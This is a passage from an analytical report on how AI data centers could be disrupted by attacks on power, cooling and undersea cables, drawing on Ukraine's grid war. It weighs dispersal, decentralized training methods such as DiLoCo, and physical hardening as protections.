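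Some developers plan to build a power plant next to their data center. One proposed campus in Utah would have a nine-gigawatt power station with its own gas pipeline. It could keep working through a regional blackout, but it would depend on its fuel supply, and anyone able to hit the campus could presumably hit the power station too. An owner would be safer with both a plant and a grid connection, each big enough to carry the whole load. An attacker would then have to disable both at once, though the owner would be paying for a lot of capacity that mostly sits idle.

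### What Russia's attacks did to Ukraine's grid

Ukraine shows what a long campaign against electricity can achieve. Its Energy Ministry counted 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025 alone, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. The IEA gives these measures of the damage:

- In 2024, Ukraine lost 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half of its peak winter consumption.
- In 2025, Ukrainian households went without power for 1,951 hours, more than a fifth of the year.
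- In mid-January 2026, during a very cold winter, demand reached 18 gigawatts and the system could supply only about 11. Parts of Kyiv had no power for 17 hours or more a day.

Russia's attacks caused enormous hardship, but after almost four years of war Ukraine's grid could still meet about 60% of demand. A one-gigawatt AI campus would have needed 9% of the remaining supply. The government could have kept it running by cutting off more homes and factories, and might well have done so if it thought AI would decide the war. In a country the size of the United States, the same campus would use well under 1% of the supply, so an attacker would have to do far more damage before there was too little electricity to run it.

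An attacker who wants to stop one AI system doesn't have to black out a whole country. Green Deal Ukraina, a research project on Ukrainian energy, points out that when a grid relies on large plants and long transmission lines, attacks can leave one region short of power even though other regions have enough capacity. A country's total capacity is therefore a poor guide to whether electricity can reach a particular data center campus.

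Cost probably wouldn't deter a great power from such a campaign. At $50,000 each, 50,000 drones would cost $2.5 billion, which is little compared with what the leading countries are investing in AI. Distance is a bigger obstacle. Russia can attack Ukraine almost every night because they share a long border, whereas China and the US are an ocean apart.

Ukraine has repaired much of its damaged power system, but has lost much of the restored capacity again. In autumn 2025, the IEA reported strong progress over the spring and summer, but warned that heavier attacks or colder weather could still cause huge disruption. Both came that winter. Ukraine then planned to restore 6.2 of 9 gigawatts of lost capacity before the next heating season, according to Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*. On September 1, *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's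 energy system* (Helme, 2026) reported that the country had completed only 47% of its winter preparation plans for the energy system. By late October, new strikes had worsened the outlook again. LB.ua's *Уже без оптимістичного сценарію* (2026) reported that Ukraine was exporting less electricity and importing more, and that scheduled outages continued.

These imports are a form of backup that an isolated country wouldn't have, much like the government data that Ukraine keeps on foreign servers.

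Russia also tried to hack Ukraine's grid, so the two kinds of attack can be compared there. The IEA cites an estimate of more than 660 cyber incidents in Ukraine since January 2022, 38 of which targeted the energy sector. In April 2022, Ukraine stopped a cyberattack intended to cut power to about 2 million people. None of the publicly reported cyberattacks on energy since the invasion had a decisive effect. Missiles and drones did nearly all of the lasting damage, even though Ukraine's software was far from perfect. This is good evidence that secure software still leaves a defender badly exposed, at least when the attacker is nearby and already at war.

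### What limited the damage

Ukraine has protected its energy equipment at three levels. The first uses sandbags, nets, concrete and gabions (wire cages filled with rock) to shield equipment from debris and near misses. The second adds electronic defenses against drones and stronger concrete barriers around important equipment. The third puts equipment underground or in shelters that can survive a direct missile strike, but Ukraine has built few of these because adding them to existing sites is slow, difficult and expensive.

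Tests found that the first two levels reduce the damage from indirect hits by about 50%. A reduction that large can let repairs outpace attacks. In an invented example, attacks destroy 1.5 gigawatts a month and crews restore 1 gigawatt, so the grid loses half a gigawatt every month. If barriers halve the damage, the grid gains a quarter of a gigawatt a month with the same crews. Real barriers do less than this because some weapons hit their targets directly. Russia has also started striking the same place twice in quick succession, which endangers repair crews and shows the limits of relying on barriers.

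Small, scattered generators in Ukraine have survived much better than large power plants. Russia has damaged or destroyed more than half of the country's centralized generating capacity, compared with 7% of its distributed capacity, such as solar panels and small gas-fired units. According to another IEA analysis, wind turbines and small gas plants are more complicated and expensive for Russia to attack than big central plants. Crews can also replace a broken solar panel or battery without shutting down the rest.

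The contrast between half and 7% probably overstates how tough small generators are. Russia had good reason to concentrate on big plants, where each missile did more damage, and it knew their locations from Soviet times. If Ukraine had only small generators, Russia would attack more of them, though they would still be harder to find and each hit would do less damage.

Scattered generators help most when the demand is scattered too. A hospital in Zhytomyr, Ukraine, uses solar power and 30 kilowatt-hours of batteries to keep its intensive care unit and surgical department running for several hours. The same batteries would run a one-gigawatt data center campus for about a tenth of a second. Ukraine has added an estimated 1.5 gigawatts of rooftop solar since the invasion, but panels there average only about an eighth of their rated power over the year, so together they would supply less than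 a fifth of what the campus needs. To get the protection Ukraine has gained from small generators, an owner would have to spread out the computers as well.

### Waiting for spare equipment

The longest outages may come from losing equipment that owners can't replace quickly. The usual example is large transformers, which change the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances or enter a site. In the mid-2020s, buyers commonly waited two to four years for a new one. If a campus lost its transformers and had no spares, it could go without grid power for longer than it would take to replace some of its chips.

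An owner who plans ahead can shorten this wait a great deal. Lithuania gave Ukraine two large transformers that Ukrainian engineers could install immediately, because both countries had inherited the same voltages from the Soviet Union. Many other donated items needed extra engineering before they would fit. Ukraine has since created a national reserve of transformers, and the IEA suggests keeping such reserves underground or in a neighboring country. Austria's grid operator has cut its range of large transformers to four standard designs, so one spare can serve in many places.

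A company that can afford a gigawatt of AI chips can afford spare transformers. But if it orders them only after an attack on its power supply, when every other victim wants them too, damage that could have delayed it for weeks with spares on hand could delay it for years.

The unprepared owner could also move the chips, as Yandex says it did with its supercomputers. But moving a whole campus requires another site with a spare gigawatt of power, which is hard to find even in peacetime. If the owner could power only a quarter of the chips elsewhere, the rest could not run, even though they were undamaged.

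A data center can cope with a partial loss of power more easily than a total one. Chips are more efficient when they run a little slower, so an AI chip held to 70% of its normal power usually keeps well over 70% of its speed. In a modest shortage, the owner can slow every chip down or shut off the less important ones.

### Why loss of cooling stops the chips so quickly

If the cooling stops and the chips keep working, the time until a rack of servers gets too hot is roughly

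*t* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T* / *P*

where *m* is the mass of the equipment, *c* is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, Δ*T* is the temperature rise it can tolerate and *P* is the power it uses. The Modern War Institute article says that an ordinary rack uses 5 to 15 kilowatts and that an AI rack can use over 100. Take a one-ton rack that needs 0.5 kilojoules to warm each kilogram by one degree Celsius and can tolerate a rise of 30 degrees. At 10 kilowatts, it takes 25 minutes to overheat, but at 100 kilowatts it takes two and a half minutes. This assumes that the heat spreads evenly through the rack. The chips themselves are small and can reach their limit in seconds.

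Stored cold water can't cool a one-gigawatt campus for long. The campus produces enough heat to warm an Olympic swimming pool by 10 degrees in less than two minutes. Owners therefore put the pumps on backup power and install more cooling equipment than they normally need, but a campus at full load still can't wait long for a repair.

The chips usually survive a loss of cooling because they shut themselves off before the heat ruins them. Two accidental cooling failures caused serious outages, but neither forced the owner to replace a building full of computers. When cooling failed in London data centers during the heat wave of July 2022, Google and Oracle shut down some of their equipment to protect it. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago halted trading on the CME futures exchange for about ten hours.

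If an attack destroyed the cooling plant, repairs would take much longer than they did after these accidents, probably months if the owner had to order large machines. In the meantime, the owner could still run as many chips as the remaining cooling allowed, rent cooling equipment or move some of the chips elsewhere.

Cooling is also a poor target for an attacker who wants to avoid hitting the data center itself, because most of the equipment is on the site. The main exception is the water supply. Some large data centers use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, much of which evaporates and carries heat away. Replacing that by truck would take several hundred deliveries a day. Newer designs that bring liquid directly to the chips can use less water, and some reuse the liquid and release the heat into the air. An owner worried about attack has a good reason to choose such a design, although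 it may use more electricity.

### Cable faults are common and repairs are slow

Undersea cables carry about 99% of the world's internet traffic, and they break often. *Is It Sabotage?*, by the telecommunications research company TeleGeography, reports an average of 199 faults a year between 2010 and 2023, based on figures from the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), the cable industry's own body. The ICPC counted over 170 repairs in 2025, according to *Submarine cable resilience*, a page from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. *Setting the Scene*, Digital Watch's summary of an ICPC session, attributes 70% of the yearly damage to fishing and ships' anchors.

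Three or four cables fail in a normal week, so cable companies have plenty of practice at finding faults, sending ships and moving traffic to other routes. This practice also helps them respond to sabotage, but the frequency of failures makes sabotage easier to pass off as an accident.

ITU's *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026) breaks a typical repair into stages:

| Stage | Typical time |
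| --- | --- |
| Find the fault | 1 to 3 days |
| Prepare a ship and get approvals | 3 to 5 days |
| Sail to the site | 2 to 5 days |
| Recover the damaged cable | Hours to several days |
| Join in a new section | 1 to 3 days |
| Lay, bury and test the cable | 1 to 3 days |

By this schedule, a ship should start work 6 to 13 days after a fault. In practice, the average wait rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024. The numbers of repairs and repair ships stayed about the same, and the ITU report attributes the longer wait mainly to the growing difficulty of getting permits. The longest delay mentioned in the ICPC session was 947 days.

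If an important AI system depended on a damaged cable, a government could waive its own permit rules, so the repair might go much faster than average. But the government couldn't do much about another country's rules, or persuade a civilian crew to stay in one place for days in a war zone. After ships and cables came under threat in the Red Sea, one African telecommunications company said in March 2024 that approval for a repair there could take up to eight weeks. The company didn't finish the repair until around the middle of the year.

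### Why a continent can reroute and an island can't

On a well-connected continent, most people hardly notice a broken cable. Two cables in the Baltic Sea failed within about a day of each other in November 2024, one between Lithuania and Sweden and the other between Finland and Germany. RIPE NCC, Europe's internet address registry, used its large network of measuring devices to compare connections before and after. It found longer delays on roughly 20% to 30% of the paths it checked between the affected countries, but no increase in lost data. Ships repaired both cables before the end of the month. When a cable between Latvia and Sweden failed in January 2025, its operator moved the traffic to other routes.

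Several cables in the Red Sea failed in September 2025. Microsoft warned its cloud customers that traffic through the Middle East would be slower, but it kept the service running by rerouting traffic. The Red Sea is one of the world's busiest cable routes, so this was a harder test than the Baltic.

Rerouting is largely automatic. Each network sends its neighbors a list of the destinations it can reach, and when a link fails, the neighbors switch to the best remaining path. This works only if another path exists and has enough capacity for the extra traffic.

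By a rough calculation, a place with one cable would lose its connection for about 23 days a year on average. With two cables that fail independently, it would lose both for about a day and a half a year, and with three, it would lose all of them for about two hours. These figures assume that each fault takes a cable out of service for 57 days (a 50-day wait and a week of repair work). There are about 500 cable systems and 200 faults a year, so an average system has a fault every two and a half years and is down about 6% of the time.

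Those figures apply to accidents that affect each cable independently. An attacker or an earthquake can cut all three cables on the same night. More cables still help because an attacker has more to cut, and separate routes help because one ship or landslide can't easily reach them all.

Cable cuts do the most harm to islands. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 broke the only international cable to Tonga, and the country spent weeks almost entirely offline. In February 2023, both cables to the Taiwan-governed Matsu Islands, close to the Chinese coast, failed within a week of each other. About 14,000 residents relied on a slow radio link until a ship repaired one of the cables at the end of March.

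An AI data center on a small island would be as easy to cut off as Matsu. Few owners would build a large one in such a place, but Taiwan is adding AI data centers, and China has a strong navy nearby. Isolating Taiwan would take a bigger operation because it has many more cables than Matsu, but repairs might be impossible during a blockade.

### Iran's threat to cables in the Gulf

Two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran has drawn up detailed plans to carry out its October 2026 threat against undersea cables, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). One said Iran would also try to prolong the disruption by preventing repairs. Success would raise *R* from weeks to the length of the war.

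Cutting the cables in the Strait of Hormuz would probably have little effect on the rest of the world. Alan Mauldin, research director at TeleGeography, told Reuters that less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through there. The Red Sea route accounts for about 3% of global international demand and around 10% of traffic between regions, but Iran has not publicly threatened the cables there.

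The Gulf states have more to lose because they have invested heavily in becoming centers for AI, and a data center built to serve foreign customers earns little if those customers can't reach it. They can fall back on land connections, and Microsoft plans to spend over $400 million on undersea and land links across the Middle East by 2030. How much of the traffic these links could carry depends on their spare capacity when the cables fail.

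The threat may be meant mainly as a deterrent. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks Iran wants Gulf governments and company executives to worry about their investments and put pressure on Washington. However, a later Jerusalem Post report, *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables*, says Iran-linked ships are suspected of mapping the cables and placing mines around them. Even if they did, this would show only preparation, and it would make the threat more credible whether or not Iran ever carried it out.

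### What a cut-off AI system can still do

A data center that loses every outside cable can keep computing, but what this is worth depends on the job.

A training run at a single site can continue after an attacker cuts the site's network cables, because the data and the chips are already there. So can AI research that stays within the site, including the intelligence recursion that MAIM's supporters fear most. The attack might make such a project harder to supervise from outside without slowing it much. Cutting cables would do more to disrupt a training run spread over several sites, which needs fast links between them.

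A system that serves the public would lose its customers as soon as its cables were cut. TeleGeography stresses in another report that satellites can't replace the cable network, which carries far more data. A cloud company therefore could not keep millions of people connected by satellite.

A government that needed only text from the system would be much better off. An 800-word answer takes up about 5 kilobytes, so a satellite link that sends 20 megabits per second could carry 500 answers a second, or 43 million a day, which is plenty for a general staff asking for advice. If nobody had already carried out a copy of the weights on a drive, the same link could send a two-terabyte set in just over nine days.

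Directing forces in the field is harder. Orders are short, but the system may need video and other data from thousands of drones or sensors to decide what to order, and the enemy will try to jam the radio links. Armed forces could depend less on distant data centers by putting smaller AI models on their own equipment. These models would be less capable than the main system but would keep working when the connection failed.

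### Comparing the three supports

The table gives typical figures for an owner who has made ordinary preparations. The entries for severe damage to power and cooling are rough estimates.

| Support | How soon its loss matters | Backup | Repair time | What stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Instantly without batteries | Minutes on batteries; often a day or two on generators; longer with an on-site plant | Hours to weeks for lesser damage; two to four years if the owner has to order a large transformer | All computing beyond what the backup can power |
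| Cooling | Seconds to minutes at full load | Spare equipment; running fewer chips | Hours for a simple fault; probably months for a destroyed plant | Computing, though the chips usually survive |
| Cables | At once for users; perhaps never for training at one site | Other cables; satellites for small amounts of data | More than 50 days' wait on average, then about a week's work | Service and coordination, but not local computing |

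Cutting power is an attacker's best chance of stopping an AI system for months without damaging its chips. Success would still depend on how much spare equipment the owner had and whether the attacker could keep attacking. In Ukraine, Russia needed thousands of attacks a year to keep the grid short of power.

An attack on power may also bring heavy retaliation. When a region loses electricity, so do its hospitals, water pumps and homes, and people can die. A government might respond to that more violently than to the loss of a company's data center. The attacker could try to cut power only to the data center's campus, but the victim would have little doubt what the target was.

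Sabotage is easier to deny than an open attack. The IEA cites attacks on Germany's power grid in January 2026 as proof that energy systems are exposed even in peacetime. But a single act of sabotage stops a well-prepared data center only if the disruption outlasts the generators and any spare connection.

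## Whether dispersal protects an AI system

An owner who can't guarantee power and connections at one site can use many sites instead. Dispersal means spreading computing, power or data so widely that no single loss is decisive. Some parts of an AI system are very easy to disperse. Training is much harder to disperse, though recent methods have made it easier.

### How much survives an attack

Suppose an attacker has ten weapons, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. (A "weapon" could be one missile or a swarm of drones.) If the owner keeps everything at one site, the chance that the site survives all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the owner splits the same capacity equally among ten sites and the attacker sends one weapon to each, 20% of the capacity survives on average. With fifty sites, the attacker can hit only ten and destroys eight on average, so 84% survives.

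In general, if *W* weapons each destroy their target with probability *p*, and the attacker sends no more than one to each of *N* equal sites, the average share that survives is

1 − *p* × *W* / *N*

Dispersal helps by giving the owner more sites than the attacker has weapons. If the attacker buys fifty weapons for fifty sites, the owner is back to 20%.

At the drone prices used earlier, and with a defense that stops 99% of drones, each hit costs the attacker $5 million. Forty more sites would add $200 million to the attacker's cost if one hit disables a site, or $2 billion if it takes ten. Both sums are small compared with the price of a $30 billion campus. Reaching fifty places deep inside another country at about the same time is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

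An average can also mislead, because a system may need some minimum number of sites to work at all. If the attacker sends one weapon to each of ten sites, the owner's chances are:

| Sites the system needs | Chance that enough survive |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 3% |
| All 10 | One in ten million |

The average surviving capacity is 20% in every row. A system that needs all ten sites gains nothing from dispersal and may be easier to stop, since the attacker can pick the site with the weakest protection. If the attacker sends two weapons to each site, the chance of keeping at least three of the ten sites falls from 32% to 0.6%. But an owner who has fifty sites and needs only fifteen can withstand ten weapons, because at least forty sites survive.

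### When sites fail together

These calculations assume that sites fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent sites fail for the same reason. Suppose each of ten sites has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. If there is also a 1% chance of something that stops every site at once, the chance of losing all ten is about 1%, and building more sites won't reduce it.

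Dispersed sites can still fail together because of a shared power grid or fuel supply, a faulty update or a government order. Sites that are too close together can also fall to the same attack. Amazon had spaced its Gulf data centers far enough apart to survive a fire, but the same drones could reach all of them. Yandex lost three of its six sites to one campaign. Ukraine avoided this problem by keeping copies abroad.

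Identical defenses are another shared weakness. Suppose all ten sites rely on the same defense, and there is an 80% chance that the attacker has found a way past it. Either every site falls or every site survives. On average, 20% of the sites still survive, but an owner who needs only one site now has a 20% chance of carrying on, compared with 89% if the sites fell independently. An owner who needs five sites is better off, with a 20% chance instead of 3%. Shared weaknesses therefore do the most harm to owners who have paid for a lot of spare capacity.

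### Dividing defenses among many sites

An owner with many sites must also decide how much protection each one gets. Game theorists study this with the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel first described in 1921. Two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. Whoever sends more forces to a battlefield wins it, and each commander tries to win as many as possible.

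Both sides do best by randomly varying how they divide their forces, because an opponent can exploit a predictable plan. If the owner spreads ten units evenly over ten sites, an attacker with ten units who guesses this can send slightly more than one unit to each of nine sites and win them all. The economist Brian Roberson published a general solution to this problem in 2006. On average, sides with equal forces each win half the sites, a defender with half the attacker's forces keeps a quarter, and a defender with twice the attacker's forces keeps three-quarters.

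These shares stay the same whether there are ten battlefields or fifty, so in this game dispersal achieves nothing. Dispersal helps in the missile example because an attacker can't divide ten missiles among fifty sites, whereas the commanders can divide their forces as finely as they like. Dispersal works to the extent that an attack has a minimum useful size. It should therefore protect better against a few large missiles than against thousands of small drones, although drones too small to do serious damage don't help the attacker.

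In real conflicts, the attacker can often see the defenses before choosing a target. Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson analyzed that case in *Choosing What to Protect* (2007). Protecting one site makes an attack on the others more likely, so the best plan may leave some sites undefended. They also found that as the number of sites grows, a defender can reduce the chance of a successful attack at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable sites stays limited. So splitting one giant campus into ten that are each still worth billions may not help much. Small generators in Ukraine fared well partly because few of them were valuable enough to justify using a missile.

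### Storing weights and running the model

The weights are easy to copy to many places. Putting a two-terabyte model on each of fifty drives costs a few thousand dollars. Even if the attacker found all fifty and had an 80% chance of destroying each, the chance of losing every copy would be about one in 70,000.

The work of running a model is also easy to spread across sites, because copies answering different people don't need to communicate with each other. But the chips that run a single copy must be close together. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta links 72 chips to act as one accelerator. A group of that size has enough memory for several copies of a two-terabyte model. A one-gigawatt campus could hold about 5,000 such groups, and in principle each could be in a different town.

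Running a model therefore belongs in the top row of the table, where one surviving site is enough to keep the service going, though for fewer users. AI systems that do research can spread out similarly, since copies can exchange findings as text, but their larger experiments face the same difficulties as training.

### Why training is hard to spread

Conventional training repeats four steps:

1. Groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of a batch of text.
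2. Each group calculates a gradient, a long list of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's predictions.
3. The groups exchange gradients and average them.
4. Every group makes the same changes to its copy and starts on the next batch.

The gradient is about as large as the model, and a large training run repeats these steps more than a million times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

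Developers also can't avoid the problem by using fewer chips for longer, because training a model could then take a decade. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares the first transformer, which trained on 8 chips for 12 hours in 2017, with Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed about 16,000 chips for two months. Using more chips means more data has to move between them every second.

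Because every group waits for the others, a fault in one machine can stall the whole run. Meta's training of its Muse Wonder model was interrupted about once every 47,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. Meta still spent more than 85% of the time on useful work in the main phase of training, so developers have become good at recovering from small faults. Losing an entire site is a much bigger disruption, but developers already have practiced routines for saving and restarting a run.

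### Training with less communication

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each site takes a copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps, perhaps several hundred. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved. If *θ* is the set of weights they all started from, *θ*ₘ is what site *m* ended up with, and there are *M* sites, the average movement is

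Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ* − *θ*ₘ)

In the simplest version, the new shared weights are *θ* − Δ, which is the average of all the sites' weights. DiLoCo does better by adding momentum, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The sites then copy the new weights and go back to training alone. If they synchronize every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 1/500 as much data.

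Synchronizing less often makes the model slightly worse, because the copies at different sites drift apart between updates. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this on a small language model at two sites, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Conventional training sent 200,000 gigabytes and reached a perplexity of 34.1. DiLoCo sent 94 gigabytes and reached 35.4 when synchronizing every 128 steps, and sent 24 gigabytes and reached 36.4 when synchronizing every 512 steps. With four sites, the 128-step version beat conventional training, so small differences in these results may be noise.

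Training becomes less efficient as it is spread across more sites. Epoch AI reports that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as training at one site for the same result. Extending that trend to fifty sites gives a factor of about 2.1, so a 100-day run would take about 210 days on the same chips. The extra 110 days would use up more than half of a six-month lead, even without an attack. An owner who wants to survive an attack without losing its lead would probably prefer a handful of sites to fifty.

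### Carrying on after losing a site

The original DiLoCo makes every site wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this wait. They divide the chips into "learners" that train independently and send pieces of their weights to a central synchronizer in the background. The synchronizer combines whatever has arrived, even if it came from only one learner. A learner that goes offline can later catch up by copying another's weights.

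*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) tested its method by simulating failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, one fails somewhere in the cluster every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster still spent 88% of its time on useful training. Conventional training managed 58% if it could shrink to work around a failure, and 27% if it could not. The resulting models were about equally good, with average benchmark scores of 64.1% and 64.4%.

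This reduces the number of sites a training run needs to keep going. A conventional run across ten sites stops when any one of them fails, and the owner has to reorganize it before the others can continue. With one learner at each site, the run can continue as long as one site and the synchronizer survive, though a single site would take about ten times as long to finish. The synchronizer is therefore an obvious target, because losing it would stop the whole run. But it needs only ordinary processors, so an owner could probably afford to keep spares in several places.

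The simulated failures were random and usually affected a small part of the cluster for a limited time. A missile disables a whole site for months, and an attacker chooses which sites to hit and when. But the team also removed entire learners during training, which is closer to what an attack would do, and the rest continued.

The same experiments bear on whether a government could pool the chips that survive an attack. Douillard and colleagues trained a model on two types of Google chip. The slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team then added further differences in speed. The model still scored about as well as one trained with every learner waiting for the others. The team also added learners at intervals during a run, to simulate spare chips becoming available every night. Doubling the number of learners this way cut training time by 25%, whereas conventional training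 got no faster because the extra learners required more communication. These models had only 2 billion parameters, but the results suggest that pooling different types of chips in different places would be easier than it would have been a few years ago.

### The largest demonstrations

| Run | Parameters | Where it took place | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 locations over the internet | Chips busy about 82% of the time |
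| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions | Over 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 20 participants over the internet | Chips busy about 94.5% of the time |
| NVIDIA test | 340 billion | Two data centers 1,000 km apart | Conventional synchronization over a long distance |

In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues) described the largest training run over the ordinary internet up to that point. Each participant had at least eight high-end chips and trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The exchange was this short because participants sent only the most important changes, in a rough form that took up less than a hundredth of the usual space. Participants could join or leave at any time. At least 70 took part over the whole run, but on average only about 17 contributed to each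 update.

The model performed about as well as Llama 2, a conventionally trained model that Meta released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* calls it a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. By a standard estimate, training it took about 5 × 10^23 operations, or 1/200 of the 10^26 that Kaplan gave as an upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026.

Covenant-72B also shows how easily a dispersed system can end up with a common cause of failure. The participants had different owners and locations, but they all exchanged updates through the same company's storage service. A long outage of that service would have stopped the training run even if no chips were damaged.

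A big company would have far more chips and better connections than these participants. To protect itself, it would use what *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls "distributed" training, in which one organization coordinates several distant sites. Some AI companies already train this way for other reasons. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to *multicluster training*, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Buildings close together offer much less protection than sites in different regions, but the engineering is similar.

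Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from the attempts that score well, is easier to spread across distant sites. Most of the computation goes to generating attempts, which only requires running the model. In INTELLECT-2, a project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as the machines updating the weights, and they could work with a version of the model that was a few updates old. As developers put a larger share of their compute into this kind of training, they can spread more of that compute across distant sites.

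### A frontier run across 23 sites

An owner who can pay for dedicated fiber-optic cable may not need a low-communication method. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out how a company could split a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern US, linked by 4,800 kilometers of cable. The run would take 5 × 10^28 operations, about 100 times as many as the largest run at the time of writing.

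The calculation goes as follows:

1. The run lasts 100 days and needs 1.8 million updates, which leaves about five seconds for each.
2. To lose no more than 5% of the time, the sites have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second.
3. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber, so distance isn't the main problem.
4. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so each link has to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Each exchange then takes about 220 milliseconds.
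5. The cable would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, or $410 million altogether.

The network would add less than 1% to the cost of the buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings would cost about $90 billion, and the chips and racks another $150 billion. The training run would finish at most five days late. For an owner with a six-month lead, that is a very small delay to accept as insurance, and much shorter than the delay DiLoCo might cause at a similar number of sites.

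Epoch AI's 23-site design synchronizes after every batch, so losing a site or a link could halt the training run until the owner rearranged it. The design was meant to get around power shortages, and an owner worried about missiles would want spare network routes and some ability to continue without every site. Each site would still contain about $10 billion worth of buildings and equipment, making it a valuable target. All of the sites would be next to gas-fired power plants, so a widespread gas shortage could affect many at once.

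### Why companies still build giant campuses

Companies are building some of the largest industrial sites in the world, which may seem odd if spreading out has so few drawbacks. Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, already joins hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings into one machine, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million chips. The company trained Muse Wonder on the first phase.

Epoch AI gives several reasons to build on a single campus instead of distant sites. A single campus is simpler to run and has fewer links that can fail. It needs permits from fewer authorities, and the company has to find skilled workers in only one place. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, while some future method might need more communication than distant sites can manage.

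The world's AI compute is less concentrated than these projects suggest, but that dispersal doesn't automatically protect a particular AI system. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centers at the end of 2025 each held the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 2% of the world's total of 15.7 million. Destroying one would hardly affect what the world could do with AI, but it could ruin one company's most advanced project, which is what matters in a race.

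Power shortages may push companies to disperse whether or not they worry about attacks. Few places can supply several gigawatts, and in the US, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. NVIDIA promotes training across several data centers as a way around limits on power, cooling and space. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites up to about a gigawatt, and to use networks of sites for projects above 10 gigawatts. An owner could then get some protection without paying extra. But companies would choose the sites for their power supply, and the sites might all be within range of the same enemy.

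Stein would go further and have companies build many modular sites so that each is a less attractive target. A company that does this alone pays the whole cost, while its competitors keep the savings from concentration. The cost looks small for well-connected sites on one continent, but it would be much higher for sites in several countries, which would need very long cables and permission from several governments.

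### More sites to guard

Dispersal makes an AI system harder to shut down, but it also makes the weights easier to steal. An attacker has to disable most of the sites to stop a well-dispersed system, but can steal the weights from any one of them. If each site has a 1% chance per year of a raid or a corrupt employee exposing the weights, the yearly chance of exposure is nearly 10% with ten sites and about 40% with fifty.

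Encryption protects stored copies of the model but does much less for sites that run or train it. Guards, inspections and background checks cost more when there are more sites, and it is hard to justify protecting a small site as heavily as a $30 billion campus. Small sites may be easier to hide, but each additional site adds people who could reveal something.

An owner could instead divide the weights so that no site has all of them. Epoch AI describes this approach, called model parallelism, in which each site handles part of the model and passes its results to the next. Pluralis Research has used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters over the internet. A thief at one site would get only a fragment, but the system would stop working if any fragment became unavailable, which puts it back in the bottom row of the table. The owner could fix that by keeping each fragment at several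 sites, but this would require more chips and create more places to guard.

More links also mean more faults. If a run depends on 23 links and each works 99.9% of the time, at least one will be down for about eight days a year in total, even without sabotage. Low-communication methods tolerate these outages better because each site can keep training alone for a while. They also let the owner use ordinary internet connections as a backup, so an attacker would have to cut many more cables to isolate a site.

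An owner might therefore disperse some parts of the system more widely than others. Encrypted backups could go almost anywhere, and less sensitive models could serve the public from hundreds of small sites. The best model could train and run at perhaps five to ten well-guarded sites in different regions, with enough spare capacity to keep working if several were lost. This would do little against an enemy with enough weapons to hit every site, but an enemy with only a few could cause only a limited setback unless it was willing to fight a much larger war.

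## Whether hardening and air defense protect a data center

An owner with five to ten important sites can afford to protect each of them, but must decide which attackers to prepare for. In 2022, gunmen attacked two electrical substations in North Carolina and cut power to about 45,000 customers for days, as Stein notes. Guards, walls and spare equipment can deal with such attackers. They help less against a hundred drones and very little against a major power's ballistic missiles, which require far more expensive measures that may still fail.

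### Barriers, nets and spare equipment

Barriers cost much less than the chips they protect. Those around Ukraine's grid equipment roughly halved the damage from near misses, and barriers might do the same for the equipment outside a data center.

Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, reports that President Putin signed a decree on critical infrastructure in late August 2026. The decree lets the government temporarily take over a facility if its operator fails to protect it adequately, including from drones. Some data centers had already begun to strengthen the defenses around their outdoor equipment. Within seven weeks of the decree, Ukrainian drones had hit three Yandex sites.

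In late October, Russia's Digital Development Ministry approved recommendations that sort important data centers into three categories.

| Category | What the site supports | Outage that would matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | Key functions of the state | One hour or more |
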